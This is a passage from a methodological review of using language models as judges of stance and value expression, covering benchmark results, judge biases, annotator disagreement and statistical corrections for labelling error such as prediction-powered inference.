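GPT-5.6 also scored lower on longer conversations, with 79.7 when there were two messages and 68.2 when there were six or more. Its scores may be somewhat lower than the model can achieve, because the researchers turned reasoning off and sent up to 100 texts in one request.

A good score on VAST didn't predict a good score on conversations. Jev, the specialised decision model, almost matched GPT-5.6 on VAST (77.9 against 78.1) at about a fiftieth of the cost, but scored 15 points lower on the conversations. A researcher who chose between them by VAST score would have taken the cheaper model, which is much worse at judging replies. Neither Dai and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tested the strongest models now available, which may well do better.

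### Stances towards "should" statements

Most benchmarks test stances on people or topics. The closest test to one using value propositions is in *Promises and pitfalls of using LLMs to identify actor stances*, for which Walker and Angst (2025) collected 1,710 German-language paragraphs from Swiss newspapers. Each paragraph mentions an organisation, and the judge decides whether that organisation supports a statement such as "Air travel should be reduced", opposes it, or takes no relevant position.

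Walker and Angst tested four versions of Meta's Llama 3 adapted to German, with seven sequences of prompts. They ran each combination twice, once with the organisation's name and once with a placeholder such as "Entity A", in case the models relied on information about the organisation from their training. The best of the 56 runs, which used the 70-billion-parameter model and a long sequence of prompts, reached a weighted F1 of 0.73. That sequence first checks whether the paragraph contains a stance, then whether the stance concerns the statement. Most runs scored above 0.5. Hiding the names made no detectable difference to accuracy, though that doesn't rule out errors that favour particular organisations.

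Weighted F1 gives common labels more influence, so it is usually higher than macro-F1. For example, the invented classifier of 220 atheism tweets in the first section has a macro-F1 of 60.4% and a weighted F1 of 72.7%. A model with a weighted F1 of 0.73 could therefore do considerably worse on the rarer labels.

Accuracy depended on the statement. Half of the runs scored above 0.78 on the statement about air travel, but the median was between 0.55 and 0.58 for the statements about parking, cycling, speed limits and electric vehicles. All five statements have the same grammatical form and come from the same newspapers, so a judge that works for one statement may fail on a similar one and needs to be checked on each.

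Some of the errors probably come from rules that the models never saw. Under the annotators' instructions, a company's product is a sign of support, so a paragraph that mentions Tesla together with electric cars counts as supporting the promotion of electric vehicles. A call for a car-free city, however, doesn't necessarily count as wanting fewer parking spaces. Both rules are defensible, but a reader could reasonably decide either case the other way. Putting such rules into the prompt would at least show whether the model misreads the text or only applies different rules.

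### Prompting or fine-tuning

For a fixed set of targets, fine-tuning a model on some labelled data usually beats prompting. *Stay Tuned* (Griswold, Robbins and Pollard, 2025) compared the two methods on tweets about Biden and Trump from the 2020 election. Two people scored each tweet from −1 to 1 for each candidate. Without tuning, scores from OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni correlated with theirs at 0.78. Including examples and step-by-step reasoning in the prompt improved the results, but tuning on 250 labelled tweets per candidate improved them more.

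The gain was largest for tweets that mention both candidates. The older methods performed very poorly on these tweets, and one that adds up the sentiment of words had a slightly negative correlation with the human scores for Biden. GPT-4 Omni performed fairly well on them before tuning, which fits the evidence that prompted models take the target into account.

Griswold and colleagues also tuned models on more than 16,000 tweets by members of Congress without anyone reading them, by assuming that members support their own party's candidate and oppose the other. In a sample of 200 tweets, the labels produced this way correlated at 0.87 with human scores. Models tuned on them improved on ordinary users' tweets too, though GPT-4 Omni gained more from human labels. This method is riskier for values. A member of a civil liberties group doesn't defend free speech in every sentence, so a model tuned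 on such labels may learn to recognise the group rather than the value.

Correlation with human scores doesn't show whether a judge rates texts too high or too low on average, which matters for alignment scores. If a judge rates every text 0.3 too high, the correlation doesn't change, but the average for the corpus rises by 0.3. A researcher who wants to say that a corpus supports a value needs the judge's average error as well as the correlation.

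### Favouring certain targets

A judge may also lean towards one label for a particular target, whatever the text says. The 2024 study by Li and colleagues, which found that GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 let positive or negative language decide the stance, calls this second problem target preference bias. To measure it, the researchers take all the texts about one target and compute the recall for each label. They then take the standard deviation of those recalls:

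spread = √[ (1/K) × Σ (rᵢ − r̄)² ]

K is the number of labels, rᵢ is the recall for label i, and r̄ is the mean of the recalls. Suppose a judge correctly identifies 90% of the texts that support free speech, 60% of those that oppose it and 60% of the neutral ones. The mean recall is 70%, the deviations are 20, −10 and −10 points, and the spread is 14.1 points. A judge with a recall of 70% for every label would have a spread of zero. The bias score is the average spread over all targets.

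The score gives the size of the imbalance but not its direction. A judge that leaned towards "for" on free speech and "against" on gun control would get the same score as one that leaned towards "for" on both. The score can also be high when the judge has no preference for a target, for instance if neutral texts are harder to recognise. It is also noisy when a label is rare. The 2016 data contain only 26 tweets that oppose concern about climate change, so a few mistakes change the recall for that label considerably.

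| Spread on the 2016 tweets, averaged over targets | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Task description only | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Told to set aside its own view of the target | 21.9 | 16.4 |
| Four worked examples | 13.5 | 27.6 |
| With the correction | 7.7 | 5.5 |

Telling the models to ignore their own attitudes hardly helped. Worked examples made GPT-3.5 more balanced but Llama 2 less balanced, so again it is hard to recommend one prompt for every model.

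The correction starts from the idea that the observed answers equal the unbiased ones multiplied by a bias:

P(observed) = P(unbiased) × P(bias)

To correct for the bias, the small classifier described earlier takes the text and the large model's label and reasoning, and outputs a corrected label. Dividing by the bias would recover the unbiased answer, but the researchers don't estimate the bias separately because it differs from text to text.

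On targets that appeared in the training data, the correction raised GPT-3.5's average F1 on the 2016 tweets from 73.3 to 76.2 and Llama 2's from 68.0 to 73.8. On VAST's new topics, the gains were 10 and 12 points. On new targets in the 2016 data, GPT-3.5 gained only one point, and when the classifier was trained without rewritten texts, the score fell from 71.5 to 61.4. A correction trained on a few targets can therefore make results worse on a new value. Some of the improvement may come from learning how a particular dataset is labelled, since the classifier trains on the gold labels. Both language models are old, and current ones may have leanings of a different size or direction.

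### Stereotypes about the writer

Dubreuil and colleagues measured the effect of writing style, described earlier, with a quantity called equal opportunity. For the label "favor" and a group of texts a, it is

EO = P(predicted favor | gold favor, group a) − P(predicted favor | gold favor, other groups)

An EO of zero means the judge correctly identifies the same share of supporting posts in both groups. If it identifies 80% of the supporting posts that are hard to read and 60% of the other supporting posts, EO is 0.20. EO for "against" is calculated the same way.

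Besides the large gap on marijuana, the study found other patterns that varied by target. Mistral, Flan and GPT-3.5 were more likely to recognise support for Barack Obama in complex posts, while Falcon showed the opposite pattern. GPT-3.5 and Llama were more likely to find opposition to gay rights in complex posts. All five models were less likely to recognise opposition to Biden in posts that were very hard to read. Results on abortion differed little between simple and complex posts.

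The abstract also says that the models link African American English with opposition to Trump, but the detailed results show only a small effect of this kind, mainly in Flan. The larger gaps between simple and complex texts could have causes other than stereotypes. The readability formula uses words per sentence and syllables per word, and both vary with what people are arguing. Short, simple posts may also leave their stance unstated more often than long ones. The prompt allowed only "favor" or "against" as answers, yet Llama gave neutral answers to 61% of the tweets about politicians. If a model declines to pick a side more often for one kind of writing, a gap appears even if the verdicts it does give are fair.

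A researcher could separate these explanations by having people write the same argument in plain and in formal language, confirming that readers assign both versions the same stance, and then comparing the judge's labels. This seems worth doing for values because campaigners, academics and teenagers may defend free speech equally often but in very different prose.

### Other languages

Accuracy in English doesn't guarantee accuracy elsewhere, but the size of the gap is uncertain. Kapočiūtė-Dzikienė, Vaškevičius and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Performance Gaps*, a report for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, used about 1,000 texts each in English, Lithuanian and Russian. The texts came from Lithuanian media, and the targets were Ukraine, Russia, NATO, the USA and China. The best weighted F1 scores for stance, with 95% confidence intervals, were:

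| Language | Best score | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.760 | ±0.007 |
| Lithuanian | 0.717 | ±0.046 |
| Russian | 0.695 | ±0.138 |

The Russian interval runs from 0.56 to 0.83 and includes the English score, so the ranking isn't secure. The report's warning of more than 300 more errors per 1,000 posts in Russian than in English doesn't follow from its scores. If F1 is treated as accuracy, the judge would make about 305 errors per 1,000 posts in Russian and 240 in English, a difference of 65.

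The best models were small ones with 7 to 9 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the labelled texts. They beat GPT-4.1 even when its prompt included five similar labelled examples. This could help researchers working in smaller languages if they can label several hundred texts. The centre's results don't cover newer prompted models, and the other tests outside English don't isolate the effect of language. For example, GPT-5.6 scored lower on Chinese conversations than on VAST, but conversations are harder to judge than single comments in any language. A cleaner test would have translators produce matched texts and annotators confirm that the translations kept the original stance.

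### When the answers were in the training data

Language models are trained on web pages that may include the test sets. The texts and labels that Dai and colleagues used date from 2016 to 2021, and anyone can download them. A model that has seen a tweet with its gold label can reproduce the label without working out the stance. Griswold and colleagues, citing a 2024 paper by Aiyappa and colleagues, list this problem, known as data contamination, among the reasons estimates from language models can be unreliable.

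If a model has memorised a share m of the test labels and is right on a share a of the rest, its measured accuracy is

measured accuracy = m + (1 − m) × a

If a model's true accuracy is 70% and it has memorised a fifth of the test labels, it would score 76%. Memorisation can also distort comparisons between models, because a newer model may have been trained on more copies of the dataset than an older one, and part of its improvement would then disappear on a new corpus. Training on the texts without the labels can also raise a model's score, because later discussion of an event may explain an obscure tweet.

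The abortion results suggest that memorisation is incomplete. The labels had been public for about ten years, and a model that could recall most of them would have scored well above 72. These results don't rule out memorisation on the other targets. Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.8 on atheism with a plain prompt, compared with GPT-4o-mini's 31.6, and the difference could reflect better inference, more memorisation or both.

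Rewording the test texts makes exact recall less useful, but a model may still recognise them. The safest check is to label texts written after the model's training data ends and to keep the labels offline until the test is over. Researchers scoring a private or recent corpus need such a labelled sample anyway.

### Judging text from the same model

When a company's model grades its own answers, as in the tests of political even-handedness described earlier, the same bias can affect both the answers and the grades. A model that treats one side's wording as neutral will tend to use that wording and then label it neutral. Nobody seems to have measured this effect directly for stance.

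The closest evidence comes from *Longitudinal Multi-Dimensional Analysis of India-Pakistan Conflict Discourse on Reddit (2019-2025)* (2026), which tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 against stance labels they had helped to set by voting on disputed cases. The paper acknowledges that this favours them over the smaller open models it tested, which had no vote. The best of the smaller models scored 0.41 for stance towards India and 0.46 towards Pakistan, compared with 0.52 and 0.56 for the human coders.

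The advantage can be large on the disputed items. Suppose three models label each of these items by majority vote, and each model guesses at random between two labels. Any one model would match the majority label 75% of the time, because it is outvoted only when both of the others disagree with it. Its random guesses would therefore appear to be 75% accurate.

Detecting a model judge's bias towards its own text requires human labels for answers from at least two models. In this invented example, each score is the share of answers supporting a value minus the share opposing it.

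| Answers written by | Human score | Score from model A as judge | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | +0.30 | +0.15 | −0.15 |
| Model B | +0.30 | +0.25 | −0.05 |

Model A underrates support by 0.05 in model B's answers and by 0.15 in its own, so it makes itself look more neutral by an extra 0.10. But A's answers might just be harder to judge. Having B label the same texts would help settle this. If B makes the same extra error on A's answers, they are probably harder to judge. If it doesn't, the more likely cause is how A judges its own text.

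## How far people agree on the right answer

Researchers check automated judges against human labels, but people often disagree about those labels. People mostly agree on whether an explicit statement is for or against something, but they agree much less on which values a text expresses, or on the stance of a text that only hints at one.

### Nineteen values in a social media post

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values?*, asked 1,079 Americans which values they saw in ordinary posts on X. The posts came from the feeds of 281 users who had installed a browser extension to record them. Each participant rated how strongly 30 posts reflected each of Schwartz's 19 values, from 0 (not at all) to 6 (strongly). This produced 32,370 annotations of 5,211 posts, with a median of six raters per post. Because a post could reflect a value by either supporting or opposing it, the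 ratings don't distinguish support from opposition.

To measure agreement, the researchers compared how two people ranked the 19 values for the same post. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. The correlation averaged 0.201 between two people, 0.260 between one person and the average of the post's other raters, and 0.165 between one person and OpenAI's GPT-4o, used without extra training.

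Two participants gave different but reasonable descriptions of a post about an American football player who thanked his fourth-grade teacher. One saw caring and dependability in it, because thanking people who inspire us is important. The other saw achievement, because the story was about the player's success.

The correlations make agreement look worse than it is. If two people each see one value in a post, but different ones, their correlation is slightly below zero, even though they agree that the other 17 values are absent. The average also leaves out cases where either person rated every value zero, even if both did. Epstein and colleagues therefore use the figures only to compare people and models with one another.

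GPT-4o's low score may partly reflect how the team chose the posts. To get enough examples of rare values, they had GPT-4o pick out posts that expressed each value, so the sample will contain many posts it picked wrongly. For humility, people gave the posts it picked an average rating of 1.43, hardly more than the 1.35 they gave the rest.

### Predicting one person's ratings

The team improved the predictions by fine-tuning GPT-4o on the average ratings of 600 posts on which people agreed most, then adjusting its predictions to each person using 25 calibration questions.

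To find good questions, the team had 51 other people rate the same 30 posts on all 19 values. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to reduce the raters' disagreements to 25 main patterns, which covered 86% of the variation. For each pattern, the team picked the post-value pair that expressed it most strongly. One question is how far a post about "getting the nice plates out for the holidays" reflects pleasure.

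For each value, another model then predicts a person's rating from the person's 25 answers and the fine-tuned model's ratings of the post.

| Compared with one person's ratings | Average rank correlation | Relative to another person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without extra training | 0.165 | −18% |
| Another person | 0.201 | |
| Average of the other raters | 0.260 | +29% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o | 0.294 | +46% |
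| Personalised predictions | 0.334 | +66% |

People therefore agreed with the personalised predictions 66% more than with another person and 28% more than with the consensus, in relative terms. About 70% of the gain over another person comes from the fine-tuned model, which gives everyone the same answer. People's readings evidently have more in common than the figure of 0.201 suggests, and personal differences explain a smaller part of their ratings.

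The test used posts the system hadn't seen, but the system had trained on other ratings from the same people. Accuracy could be lower for a newcomer who answers only the 25 questions.

### What training and discussion can remove

Epstein and colleagues had participants practise on four posts until they got them right, then answer at least two of four test questions correctly. ValueEval'24 went much further, using annotators whom Kiesel and colleagues describe as value scholars. Team leaders discussed disputed sentences with them before settling the final labels. The overall alpha before the labels were settled was 0.546, but agreement varied widely between languages.

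| Language | Alpha | Sentences with a value |
|---|---|---|
| Greek | 0.696 | 61.5% |
| French | 0.685 | 30.4% |
| Italian | 0.610 | 63.2% |
| Hebrew | 0.557 | 85.9% |
| Bulgarian | 0.495 | 64.1% |
| Turkish | 0.463 | 47.3% |
| Dutch | 0.411 | 36.6% |
| English | 0.409 | 30.6% |
| German | 0.367 | 53.3% |

The 0.546 and Epstein and colleagues' 0.201 are different statistics from different tasks, so the gap between them doesn't measure the benefit of training. The differences between languages also don't show which team worked best, because each team labelled different texts.

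A dominant label can also lower alpha and similar measures, even when annotators mostly agree. In *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), three annotators gave identical labels to 84% of the items in one language, but a chance-corrected measure of their agreement was only 0.25. In *Counting on Consensus*, James (2026) recommends reporting confidence intervals and the patterns of disagreement, which would help readers interpret such low scores.

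Training can correct annotators' misunderstandings of a definition, and guidelines can settle conventions, such as whether a news report of a ban counts as opposing free speech. Two people can agree closely when the labeling scheme is clear. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, two annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 on whether a value was present.

Training and guidelines cannot supply information that the text leaves out, or make the boundaries in Schwartz's circle less arbitrary. A rule can make one team consistent, but another team could be equally justified in drawing the line elsewhere.

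Another drawback of discussion is that people may give way to a confident colleague or the team leader. Kiesel and colleagues say settling the disputes improved the labels, but give no agreement figure for the final versions. A second team could test that claim by settling the same disputes independently.

### What annotators know about the author

*ConStance* (Joseph, Friedland and colleagues, 2017) tested how background information changes stance labels. Crowd workers read 562 tweets and judged whether each writer supported Donald Trump, Hillary Clinton or neither. At least three workers saw each tweet alone, and others saw it with one of five additions: the writer's name and picture, full profile, two earlier tweets, two earlier political tweets, or registered party.

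The majority labels from all six conditions matched for only 43% of tweets. Chance accounts for some of the disagreement, since a majority of three people is unstable. If context had no effect and annotators agreed about as often as these did, a simple model with two labels predicts that all six majorities would match for about half of the tweets.

The clearer sign of an effect is the kind of error workers made. Those who saw the tweet alone, or with a profile, chose "neutral" too often, while those who saw the author's party too often found a stance that the text didn't express. Knowing the party also raised average agreement with the majority from 84% to 88%, so some of the added agreement was probably on wrong answers.

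Joseph and colleagues wanted to know whom a tweet's author supported, and they judged this from the author's whole timeline. A worker who correctly saw no stance in a tweet could therefore be wrong about its author, but would be right in a study of what texts express. If a judge will see only the text, annotators should see only the text too, or the judge will be marked wrong for lacking information they had.

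van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues (2025), in *Whose truth is it anyway?*, varied the text as well as the context, with 2,000 participants in the Netherlands and 2,000 in the United States. One American sentence was that Republicans "say immigration should be made more difficult". Its vague counterpart was that they "say many immigrants are crossing our borders", which doesn't state a position. Some participants saw the party's name and others saw "X".

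Participants nearly always identified the stance of the explicit sentences, but they also read a stance into most of the vague ones. In an exploratory analysis, about 85% of participants did so when they saw the party's name and 80% when they didn't. Removing names from a corpus is therefore unlikely to stop readers from inferring a stance from vague sentences.

### Annotators' own views

People's opinions affect their labels too, but the measured effects on stance are small. Luo, Card and Jurafsky (2020), in *Detecting Stance in Media on Global Warming*, collected eight labels for each of 2,050 statements from news articles. Annotators decided whether each statement expressed the view that global warming is a serious concern. Republicans were about 1.05 times as likely as others to answer "agree", so if 40% of other annotators chose that label for a statement, about 42% of Republicans would.

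Van der Velden and colleagues found no overall link between how far a participant's politics were from the party's and whether the participant answered correctly. They found some effects for vague sentences, but these were small and differed between the two countries. In the abstract, they warn that ideology can interfere with judgment, which is a somewhat stronger claim than these results support.

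Epstein and colleagues found that for eight of the 19 values, including self-directed thought and self-directed action, how strongly people held the value predicted how they rated posts on it. Those two values are the closest to free speech, and Republicans were also more likely to see both in a post. Annotators' backgrounds could therefore affect how often they find free speech in a corpus, though not necessarily whether they think the corpus supports or opposes it. Similarly, *Agree to Disagree?* reports that crowd workers who were affected by marginalisation, or aware of it, labelled racism differently from others.

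A high alpha doesn't rule out such effects. People disagree about hate speech laws, so five civil liberties lawyers might agree perfectly that a text praising such a law is "against" free speech, while a panel from minority groups might agree perfectly that it is "for" free speech.

### Noise or valid readings

Researchers have traditionally treated disagreement between annotators as noise. They assume that each text has one right label, that annotators sometimes miss it, and that a majority vote removes most of their mistakes. Plank (2022), in *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, objects that some texts have several plausible answers and that people can differ for good reasons. Researchers who follow perspectivism, the approach built on this objection, keep the differing labels as information about how people read the text.

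In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), two people each read 1,000 short Russian texts and chose the main value in each text from a list of ten. They chose the same value for 62.4% of the texts. Individually, they matched the dataset's own label 78.1% of the time. Both matched it for 61.1% of the texts, close to the 61.0% expected if their misses were independent (0.781 × 0.781). They agreed on a value other than the label for only 1.3%.

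This is the pattern to expect if answers vary randomly around a right one, because if a second reading had been popular, there would have been more agreement on other values. However, these texts may be clearer than ordinary ones, because two models had agreed on the label for each.

*Will Annotators Disagree?* (Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that looks more like valid disagreement. Annotators were given the argument that a multi-party system would bring new ideas forward. One annotator linked it to universalism, perhaps because such a system gives everyone an equal chance, and another to achievement and personal security, perhaps because such a system solves problems better.

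The researchers trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to predict which arguments four annotators would disagree about. It reached an F1 of 0.80, compared with 0.51 for random guessing. This suggests that the disagreements weren't purely random slips, which would be hard to predict from a text. It doesn't prove that the annotators' different readings were all valid, because difficult texts also cause more mistakes.

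Most datasets probably contain both kinds of disagreement, and *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) assumes neither in advance. One way to separate them is to have the same people label the same texts again. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) found that annotators agreed with their own earlier labels more than with each other's in nearly every dataset. Someone who changes a label probably made a mistake at least once. Someone who repeats a label that others disagree with has either a different reading or a lasting misunderstanding, and asking for their reasons can help to tell which. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) does something similar by examining the cues behind each label.

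The two views lead to different gold labels. Suppose ten people read the post "Say that at work and you'll be fired" and judge its stance on "people should be free to speak their minds". Four choose "against" because they read it as approval, three choose "for" because they read it as a complaint, and three choose "neither". If the disagreement is noise, the researcher should collect more labels or more context until one answer is clearly the most common. If all the readings are valid, the gold label "against" misrepresents six of the ten readers, and the researcher should report 40% "against", 30% "for" and 30% "neither".

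Van der Velden and colleagues suggest deciding how to handle differing interpretations based on the study's purpose, much as with sarcasm. A study of newspaper bias needs one consistent definition of stance and annotators trained to apply it, while a study of effects on readers needs the range of readers' interpretations.

Models can also learn from the full distribution of answers. *Embracing Diversity* (2025) proposes training stance classifiers on "soft labels", which assign a proportion to each answer instead of selecting one. Luo and colleagues did this by weighting each label by its estimated probability, which significantly improved accuracy on their validation data.

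However, estimating the distribution of answers takes more annotators than finding the majority answer. If four of six people choose "against", the share of the population they came from who would choose it could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 90%. The distribution also includes people's mistakes, so it still needs checks like the ones above.

### Why agreement is not a ceiling

Researchers often assume that a program's accuracy can't exceed the level of agreement between people. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* adopted this as its main hypothesis, but Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) used simulations to argue against it in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*.

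Suppose, for example, that every text is either "for" or "against", and each annotator is right 70% of the time, with independent mistakes. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). But the majority of five annotators is right 84% of the time, because those who are right usually outvote those who are wrong.

| Comparison | Agreement |
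|---|---|
| Two annotators | 58% |
| One annotator and the majority of five others | 63% |
| A perfect judge and one annotator | 70% |
| A perfect judge and the majority of five | 84% |

The perfect judge still loses 16 points because the majority label is sometimes wrong. This limit depends on the number of annotators as well as on how often they agree. With nine annotators, the perfect judge would score 90%.

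A model judge can agree with the majority of human raters more closely than any two raters agree with each other. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people rated images, and their average pairwise kappa was 0.53. A model judge's kappa with their majority rating was 0.73, higher than that of any pair of people. Its kappa with each person separately was only 0.53 to 0.58, so its advantage came largely from being compared with a majority.

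If readers' differing interpretations are valid, a judge can score perfectly against the consensus even when many readers disagree with it. Suppose 60% of readers think a text is "for" a value and 40% think it is "against". Two readers chosen at random would agree only 52% of the time, but a judge that answers "for" would match the majority of any large panel. It would score 100% on such texts, even though 40% of readers interpret them differently.

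The estimated limit also changes with the assumptions. *Explainable Agreement through Simulation for Tasks with Subjective Labels* (2018) simulated the best possible score for detecting controversial topics. The typical result ranged from 0.725 to 0.890, depending on how the simulation defined the truth and the system. The best published system had scored 0.856, which is above the limit under some assumptions and below it under others.

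Claims that a model matches human accuracy need the same care. Luo and colleagues' BERT classifier matched the combined labels 75% of the time, compared with an estimated 71% for people. With 200 test sentences, the margin of error is about six points, so we can safely conclude only that BERT predicted the group's label about as well as an individual annotator did, not that it classified the sentences as well as the whole group. If the labels are mostly noise, a second panel's consensus would be a fairer benchmark.

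If people's differing readings of a text are valid, the judge should agree with individual readers at least as well as those readers agree with each other. Epstein and colleagues' fine-tuned model passes this test on average. But personalising the predictions improved them more for men and for Republicans, perhaps because the shared predictions had fitted these groups less well. A judge that passes on average should therefore be compared with each group of readers separately too.

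## What labelling errors do to an alignment score

Labelling errors push an alignment score in a particular direction. How far they push it depends on which errors the judge makes and on how many texts support the value. The arithmetic is simplest when every text is either for or against the value and the judge uses only those two labels:

- p is the true share of texts that support the value.
- s is the chance that the judge labels a supporting text "for".
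- c is the chance that the judge labels an opposing text "against".

Supporting texts make up a share p of the corpus, and the judge gets a share s of them right. Opposing texts make up the remaining 1 − p, and the judge wrongly labels a share 1 − c of them "for". The observed share of "for" labels, q, is therefore

q = sp + (1 − c)(1 − p)

This rearranges to q = (1 − c) + (s + c − 1)p, and solving for p gives the correction:

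p = (q + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits the correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The correction fails when s + c = 1, because the judge is then equally likely to label supporting and opposing texts "for", so its labels carry no information.

With s = c = 0.8, which is realistic for recent judges, the scores come out like this:

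| True share of support | Observed share |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.74 |
| 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.26 |

The errors pull every score towards the middle. A nearly unanimous corpus looks only fairly favourable. The gap between the first two corpora shrinks from 30 points to 18 because the formula multiplies every gap by s + c − 1, which is 0.6 here.

Scores move towards 50% only when the two error rates are equal. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), Lee, Zeng and colleagues consider a judge that misses 10% of the positive cases and wrongly accepts 30% of the negative ones. This judge overstates the share of positive cases when the true share is below 75% and understates it when the true share is above 75%. It would give an evenly divided corpus a score of 60%.

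### How unequal errors reverse a ranking

Judges are less accurate on implicit stances, and some authors and models write less explicitly than others, so labelling errors can put the scores in the wrong order. This wouldn't happen if the judge made the same errors on every corpus. In this invented example, model B supports free speech more often than model A, but its support is often indirect, so the judge misses about a third of it.

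| | True share | s | c | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.620 |
| Model B | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.605 |

Model A comes out ahead, although B is 20 points more supportive.

Collecting more answers makes this worse. With 1,000 answers per model, A's lead is 1.5 points with a margin of error of 4.3, so a careful researcher would call it a tie. With 100,000 answers per model, the margin shrinks to 0.4 points, and the wrong ranking looks certain. The usual margin of error covers only chance in which answers were sampled, not s and c, which stay the same however many answers the judge labels.

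Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates doesn't help either. If the researcher measures s = c = 0.8 on model A's answers and applies those rates to both models, A's corrected score is 0.70 and B's is 0.675. Getting B's score back to 0.90 requires error rates measured on B's own answers.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports such a reversal in real data. Two LLM judges marked biology answers by Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B as correct or incorrect. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher, but the two judges' raw scores put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates widened the false gap to 33 and 22 points. The judges could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (s + c − 1 was 0.09 and 0.18), but did better on Qwen's (0.38 and 0.53). The same arithmetic applies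 to judging stance, although the task is different.

Fiedler recommends checking whether s + c − 1, known as Youden's J, differs between the models. Even if J is equal, it isn't safe to assume the same error rates for both models. A judge with s = 0.9 and c = 0.7 on one model, and s = 0.7 and c = 0.9 on another, has a J of 0.6 for both. If both models truly support the value 70% of the time, the judge gives them scores of 0.72 and 0.52.

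### What to do with "neither"

Most corpora also contain texts that take no side. Many scores leave these texts out and measure the share of support among the rest. Suppose a corpus has 100 posts for free speech, 100 against it and 800 that take no side. The judge correctly labels 90 of the supporting posts but only 60 of the opposing ones, which are less direct. It labels the other 50 posts in these two groups "neither", and it labels 40 of the 800 posts that take no side "for". The score is then 130 out of 190, or 68% support, when the true share is 50%.

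| Score | True value | Observed value |
|---|---|---|
| "For" as a share of texts that take a side | 50% | 68% |
| "For" minus "against", divided by all texts | 0 | +0.07 |
| "For" as a share of all texts | 10% | 13% |

The judge never labelled support as opposition or opposition as support, but leaving out the texts it labelled "neither" makes an evenly divided corpus look strongly in favour of free speech. The 40 texts it wrongly labelled as taking a side are only 4% of the corpus, but they are 21% of the texts that remain.

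Whether a score counts neutral answers can change a ranking even when every label is right. Suppose model C writes 90 answers for a value, 10 against and 900 that take no side, while model D writes 600 for, 200 against and 200 neutral. If the score is the share of "for" answers among those that take a side, C scores 90% and D 75%. If it is the number "for" minus the number "against", divided by all answers, C scores +0.08 and D +0.40. The first score measures how often a model supports the value when it takes a side, and the second measures net support across all its answers. A researcher should publish the shares of "for", "against" and neutral answers so that readers can compute either score.

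The correction also works with three labels if s and c are replaced with a table of how often the judge gives each label to each kind of text. A computer then solves the resulting equations.

### Corrections from a hand-labelled sample

To correct a score, a researcher needs hand labels for some of the texts. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, uses them to measure the judge's average error directly, without estimating s and c:

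corrected share = judge's share in the corpus + (annotators' share in the sample − judge's share in the sample)

Suppose the judge labels 62% of 20,000 answers "for". In a random sample of 200, the judge labels 60.5% "for" and the annotators label 69% "for". The judge's share is 8.5 points too low on the sample, so the corrected share for all 20,000 answers is 70.5%.

The method makes no assumption about how the judge works. If the judge is poor, though, the correction can be less precise than the hand labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this with a weight, λ:

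corrected share = annotators' share in the sample + λ × (judge's share in the corpus − judge's share in the sample)

Setting λ = 0 ignores the judge, and setting λ = 1 gives the original method. The researcher uses the data to choose the value in between that gives the smallest margin of error. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, even when the judge is biased.

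The formulas in these papers give the following approximate margins for model A, with 200 random hand labels and a very large number of judge labels.

| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Hand labels alone | ±6.4 points |
| Correction with s and c | ±9.2 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | ±6.1 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ (0.53) | ±5.2 points |

The gain from the judge is modest. Even with the best λ, 200 hand labels plus a judge that is right 80% of the time are worth about 295 hand labels. With a judge that is right 95% of the time, they would be worth about 900.

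Correcting with s and c does worse here than ignoring the judge. Lee and colleagues derive a condition under which this correction can beat the same number of hand labels. A judge that is equally accurate on both kinds of text meets it only if it is right at least 85% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on human preferences between chatbot answers met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark.

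The s-and-c correction does have an advantage when the hand labels come from an older corpus. Suppose the old corpus was evenly divided and s = c = 0.8. The judge's errors cancelled out there, so prediction-powered inference with λ = 1 makes no correction. On a new corpus with 90% support, it would leave the score at 74%, while the s-and-c correction would give 90%. But the s-and-c correction works only if s and c are the same in both corpora, which was not true of models A and B. Hand-labelling a fresh random sample from each corpus avoids both problems.

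Design-based supervised learning extends the idea to comparisons between groups, such as whether older authors support free speech more than younger ones. The researcher decides each text's chance of being in the hand-labelled sample, which must be known and above zero. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, then train a model to predict the human label from the judge's label and other information about the text. Each text gets the value

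predicted label + (human label − predicted label) / chance of selection

where the second term applies only to hand-labelled texts. If the researcher samples 100 of 10,000 texts at random, the chance is 0.01. A sampled text with a prediction of 0.7 and a human label of 1 gets 0.7 + 0.3/0.01 = 30.7. That would be absurd as a label for one text, but the text stands in for 100 like it, and the average over the corpus comes out right. The chance can also vary, so a researcher can hand-label 10% of the texts that seem implicit and 1% of the others.

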